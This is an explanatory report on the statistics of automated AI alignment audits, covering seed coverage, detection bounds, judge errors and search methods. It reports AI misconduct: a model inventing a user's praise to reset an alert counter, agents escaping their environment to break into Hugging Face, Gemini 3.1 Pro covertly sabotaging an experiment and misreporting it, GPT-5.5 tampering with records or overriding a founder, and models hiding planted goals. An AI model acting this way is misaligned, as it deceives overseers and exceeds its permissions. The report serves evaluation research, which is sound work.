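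The September audit added scenarios and dimensions of this kind. One dimension covers seriously harmful actions that a target takes after deciding its situation isn't real. Anthropic said it made the additions because models are getting better at escaping from test environments, and didn't mention the incidents as the reason. On the new scenarios, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm when convinced they were in a simulation.

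However, an audit can only imitate this situation, because a target that concludes nothing around it is real is usually right. In the incidents, the models had good reason to believe the same thing but were wrong, which made the incidents dangerous.

### Ways to widen coverage

The 70 seeds that Anthropic added for Petri 2.0 improved coverage more than precision. Going from 111 to 181 seeds reduces the standard error by only about a fifth. But the new seeds include situations such as collusion between AI agents, conflicts between professional duties and ethics, and access to a second model with no safety training. A few seeds on a new subject can't measure how often a behavior occurs, but they can reveal a serious problem that the old set could not have found.

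New seeds also change the mix of scenarios, so a model's average may rise only because the new seeds are harder. An evaluator should therefore report results for the old and new seeds separately at first and run earlier models on both.

Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute seeds to Petri's public library. People from other professions and countries will think of situations that AI safety researchers wouldn't, such as those a hospital pharmacist or a court interpreter deals with every day. The main drawback of a public library is that developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and good results on its seeds would then be poor evidence of how a model behaves on unfamiliar ones. An evaluator could keep some contributed seeds private for this reason.

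Records of real use can also provide ideas for seeds. Someone using Fable 5.1 inside Anthropic had it count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had said "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. An auditor probably wouldn't have thought to write a seed for that. Anthropic starts some audit sessions from real internal sessions, but does so sparingly, because this can tie the audit too closely to one situation and because one model's transcripts are unnatural material for another.

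Searching records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

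AI models can also write the seeds, as they write the scenarios in Bloom. This takes much less work than writing them by hand, but the seeds reflect the model's tendencies, such as GPT-5's tendency to write neutral political questions. Using several models to write the seeds would help, at least where their tendencies differ.

Bloom also has a diversity setting, which controls how many scenarios are separate ideas and how many are variations on another scenario. Suppose 100 scenarios consist of 20 ideas with five variations each, and scores for variations on the same idea have a correlation of 0.7. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8, so the 100 scenarios estimate the average score about as precisely as 26 independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 56 independent scenarios. The scenarios cover 20 situations in both cases.

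Near-duplicate seeds are still useful for understanding a known failure. If a target fails one version of a scenario and passes four others, the failure may depend on a detail of the wording. If it fails all five, the situation itself is probably the problem. Seeds about other situations are better for finding unknown failures.

An evaluator could automate the search for new seeds by having a model propose some, running short audits on them and generating variations on the ones that elicit misbehavior. This can find failures efficiently, but it is a poor way to compare models. The search favors seeds that elicit misbehavior from the model used in the trials, and it tends to fill the set with variations on its first successes. Rewarding unfamiliar scenarios would help reduce this repetition. The resulting seeds belong in a separate list for finding problems, and their scores should be left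 out of the overall average.

A more direct test of whether coverage matters would be to have a second team write its own seeds from the same list of behaviors, without seeing the first team's work. Suppose the first team's 111 seeds put model A ahead by 0.02 and the second team's 111 put B ahead by 0.06. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the difference between the two results is 0.034. The results differ by 0.08, or 2.4 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. The order of the models would then depend on who wrote the seeds. Agreement between the teams would be reassuring, but less so if they worked in the same office and had read the same papers.

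## How likely is an audit to miss a rare behavior?

An audit of about a hundred runs will usually miss a behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs. If none of the runs show the behavior, its true rate could still be as high as 2.7%. An audit of thousands of runs is much more likely to catch the behavior if it can appear in any situation. If the behavior needs a particular trigger, the audit can find it only if a seed creates that trigger.

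### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose a target shows a behavior in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* runs is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Audits can catch frequent failures with few checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether staff still understand research that AI has automated, calculates that 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. But a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only a 10.5% chance of appearing in 111 runs, and a 94.5% chance of appearing in 2,900.

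The same formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean audit. At that rate, an audit would come out clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing it in 1983. The rule gives a one-sided 95% bound, which is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval (3.3% for zero cases in 111 runs).

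| Independent runs | Highest plausible rate after zero cases | Chance of seeing a 1% behavior | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behavior | Chance of seeing a 0.01% behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2.7% | 67% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 362 | 0.8% | 97% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 2,900 | 0.1% | Over 99% | 94.5% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last row shows the scale used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study done at OpenAI. The study took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. At that sample size, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

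Real audits support weaker bounds than those in the table because runs of the same seed are correlated. If the seed alone decided whether the behavior appeared, the 2,900 runs in the Claude Sonnet 5 audit would count as only 1,450 independent runs, and the bound would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

The judge can also miss cases. If it recognizes only 60% of them, zero flagged transcripts in 111 runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 4.4%. Some judges miss far more than that in unfavorable conditions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed judges transcripts in which a target had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether the target had complied. They told the judges that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude judges wrongly answered "compliant"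 in 62% to 86% of calls. A stricter definition of compliance cut this to between 7% and 23%, though some of the judges then often declined to answer. The researchers had chosen issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so judges probably make this mistake much less often in ordinary audits.

A published rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Ten cases in 2,900 runs would round to 0%, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no cases.

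Even an accurate count of zero may barely change what a reader should believe about a rare behavior. Suppose a model's rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. Finding no instances in 111 runs is 0.95 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it shifts the odds by only about 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same calculation for 520 prompts and gets a ratio of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

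### Why repeats cannot replace seeds

A behavior can be rare because it is unlikely in every situation, or because it is likely in only a few. Running the same prompt many times is good at finding the first kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that for some queries, harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature 0, and concluded that three or fewer samples of a prompt can't establish that a model handles it safely.

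Repeating an audit will not reveal a behavior if its trigger never appears. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors for testing auditors, includes one model trained to give Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor could talk to this model thousands of times without seeing anything odd if no simulated user mentioned working at Anthropic.

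Suppose a trigger is present in a share *t* of situations, and the target misbehaves in a share *q* of runs when it is. With *S* randomly drawn seeds and *R* runs of each, the chance of missing the behavior is:

[1 − *t* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴿ)]ˢ

The inner bracket is the chance that at least one of *R* runs shows the behavior when the trigger is present. The table assumes that the trigger appears in 1% of situations and that the model misbehaves in 20% of the runs that contain the trigger.

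| Design | Conversations | Chance of missing the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 111 seeds, 1 run | 111 | 80% |
| 111 seeds, 5 runs | 555 | 47% |
| 111 seeds, 20 runs | 2,220 | 33% |
| 555 seeds, 1 run | 555 | 33% |
| 2,220 seeds, 1 run | 2,220 | 1% |

With 111 seeds, the chance of a miss can't fall below 33%, because that is the chance that none of the seeds contains the trigger (0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33). An evaluator who treated all 2,220 conversations as independent would calculate a 1% chance of a miss for both of the largest designs, which is far too low for the one with 111 seeds.

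Real seed sets aren't random draws, so the chance of missing a rare behavior could be higher or lower than random sampling would suggest. A seed author who suspects a trigger can include it in ten seeds, however rare it is in practice, but a trigger nobody has thought of may have almost no chance of appearing.

### What an average hides

A target that scores 10 on one of 111 seeds and 1 on all the others averages 1.08. A target that scores 2 on nine seeds and 1 on the rest has the same average, although it never did anything worse than a minor lapse. In an audit with 2,900 runs, one transcript that scores 10 instead of 1 raises the average by 0.003 points.

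Sheahan and Carroll found indirect evidence that Petri's averages may mostly reflect common failures. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge counted how often each model's replies contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri's seeds target high-stakes behavior.

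One possible explanation is that models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common problems such as overcompliance and hallucination account for much of a model's Petri average. They don't know which is right, but if the second is, a model could rank first on Petri's average and still have an unusually bad rare failure.

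Reporting the highest score alongside the average would make such a failure visible. But the highest score depends on the size of the audit, so a larger audit tends to make the same model look worse. If 1% of a target's runs score 9 or more, an audit with 111 runs will contain such a score 67% of the time, and an audit with 2,900 runs will almost always contain one.

Keeping the highest score from several runs has a similar effect on every scenario. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) used Bloom to test a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, for encouraging self-harm. With one run per scenario, the average score was 23.5% of the maximum. When they ran the same model on the same scenarios eight times each and kept each scenario's highest score, the average rose to 51%.

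A count of transcripts above a threshold is easier to compare, because dividing it by the number of runs gives a rate that doesn't systematically grow with the size of the audit. But when real cases are rare, the judge's errors can outnumber them. If a judge wrongly flags one clean transcript in 1,000, an audit with 2,900 runs will contain about three false cases. Someone therefore has to read the flagged transcripts, which is practical for a handful but not for hundreds.

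### How much a harder search finds

Unlike an ordinary audit, which gives the target a chance to misbehave, a search adapts to what the target does and keeps trying to make it misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through channels outside their intended environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, researchers divided the incident into four steps and tried to reproduce the misaligned behavior in each step with automated audits built on Petri. The open model GLM 5.2 was both the auditor and the target, and the auditor received little more than a general description of each behavior.

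The audits reproduced the behavior in all four steps, but the number of attempts needed varied widely. One step had a much lower elicitation rate than the others and accounted for most of the computation. If each audit succeeds with probability *p*, reaching an 80% chance of at least one success takes about 1.6/*p* audits, so a behavior with a 20% elicitation rate needs 8 and one with a 1% rate needs 161. The researchers also ran the audits in waves, with another model reviewing each wave and suggesting what to try next. This reduced the computation needed for an 80% chance of success on the hardest step by a factor of 2.2.

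These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Standard alignment tests did not cover most of the behaviors, so an ordinary audit before the incident would probably have missed them however much computing power it used.

In 2025, Anthropic tested an AI investigator on a harder search, using a model trained to conceal a planted goal. Under realistic conditions, a single investigation found the goal 13% of the time. It often failed because the investigator fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

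That is a large improvement, but smaller than independent investigations should produce, since four of them would already have a 43% chance of at least one success. Either the investigations tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling sometimes lost a correct answer. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) shows a similar pattern in finding faults in virtual worlds, where the success rate was 35.8% with one AI explorer and 55.9% with six. Six independent explorers with the same chance on every task would have reached 93%, so some faults must be much harder to find than others.

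Pooling findings from different models may help more than pooling findings from copies of one model. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the best single model found 13 of 24 known problems in a benchmark, and five models together found 20. Each of the five found something the others missed.

In AuditBench, a more recent study of hidden behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator submit up to ten guesses about each model. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which generate many varied prompts automatically. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, because both the investigator and the models were different. The investigator reliably found behaviors that appeared in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed behaviors that depended on context, because it never saw them.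 With the best tools, it did find the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Those tools had the model write user messages itself, and some mentioned working at Anthropic.

An audit can also search over the target's replies. Skapars and Manino combined the target's next-word probabilities with those of the same model when prompted to show the behavior. This favors replies that are plausible for the unprompted model but would rarely come up by chance. Across six combinations of model and behavior, matching the score of one such reply took a median of 48.5 ordinary samples, with a range of 11 to 898.

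A version that also let the auditor learn from earlier attempts found more of the behavior than ordinary Bloom did in 30 of 32 combinations, and it changed the ranking of the models. Ordinary Bloom made Qwen3.5-4B look more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviors, including dangerous medical advice. The stronger search found the two equally unsafe. All four models tested were small, and the method needs access to the target's word probabilities, which outside auditors of commercial models often lack.

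Finding a behavior through such a search doesn't show how often it occurs. Skapars and Manino found similar gaps between ordinary and steered scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement in the same model, but matching the steered score took 63 ordinary samples for one behavior and 898 for the other.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* recovers the rate with importance sampling. The evaluator samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

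estimated rate = average of [1 if harmful, otherwise 0] × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's rate is then 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%. An evaluator could estimate that rate from a few hundred samples instead of many thousands, if the altered model produces every kind of harmful reply that the original would. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests search methods partly on how well their samples cover the ways a model would naturally show a behavior.

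A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence than a clean ordinary audit, but only if the search would have succeeded more often on a worse model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a procedure that draws out harm from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. For a behavior with a rate of 0.1%, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds that much. If the procedure succeeded 90% of the time on both kinds of model, a failed attempt would not change the odds.

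The auditor's materials can also weaken a search. In the coding audits by Slater and colleagues, the reward hacking averages fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 when the auditor received a real codebase to make the scenarios more realistic.

### What one bad transcript shows

When Anthropic released Petri, it noted that individual cases of concerning behavior are informative regardless of the summary scores and deserve further investigation. It found the tool most valuable when researchers tracked the scores and also read the transcripts carefully.

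One genuine case proves that the model can behave this way, which no number of clean runs can disprove. For rare behaviors, a single case can also be better evidence about the rate than a clean result. In the earlier comparison between a given rate and half that rate, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* finds that one case in *n* runs shifts the odds more than a clean result does if the higher rate is below about 0.69/*n*, or 0.6% for 111 runs. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence.

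Someone still needs to check that the judge read the transcript correctly, that the auditor didn't simply tell the target to misbehave, and that the target didn't treat the situation as a game.

Lynch and colleagues built their case studies around single transcripts they had reviewed by hand. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment but has to run it anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment and reported that it had gone normally. The researchers then ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

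The original transcript therefore reflected a strong tendency in one model, but an evaluator could not have known that, or whether other models would do the same, from the transcript alone. The ten clean models had no covert cases in 200 runs combined, which puts an upper bound of 1.5% on their average rate. Each model had only 20 runs, so its own rate in this scenario could be as high as 14%.

The clean results may also be due more to the scenario than to the models. Lynch and colleagues had developed it mainly by testing versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that another model's rate might be low only because they hadn't found the version that would affect it. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in real use.

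A single transcript may not be typical of the model that produced it. In a second scenario, a company founder asks an assistant to help hide a payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, but in at least one run it went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors. A reader who saw only one of these transcripts could conclude that the model was too obedient or too ready to act on its own, depending on which one they saw.

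An evaluator who finds a bad transcript should therefore run its seed many times on every model of interest. Twenty runs are enough to confirm a strong tendency, but a model that misbehaves in a tenth of runs would still have a 12% chance of showing no misbehavior in any of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29 runs per model.
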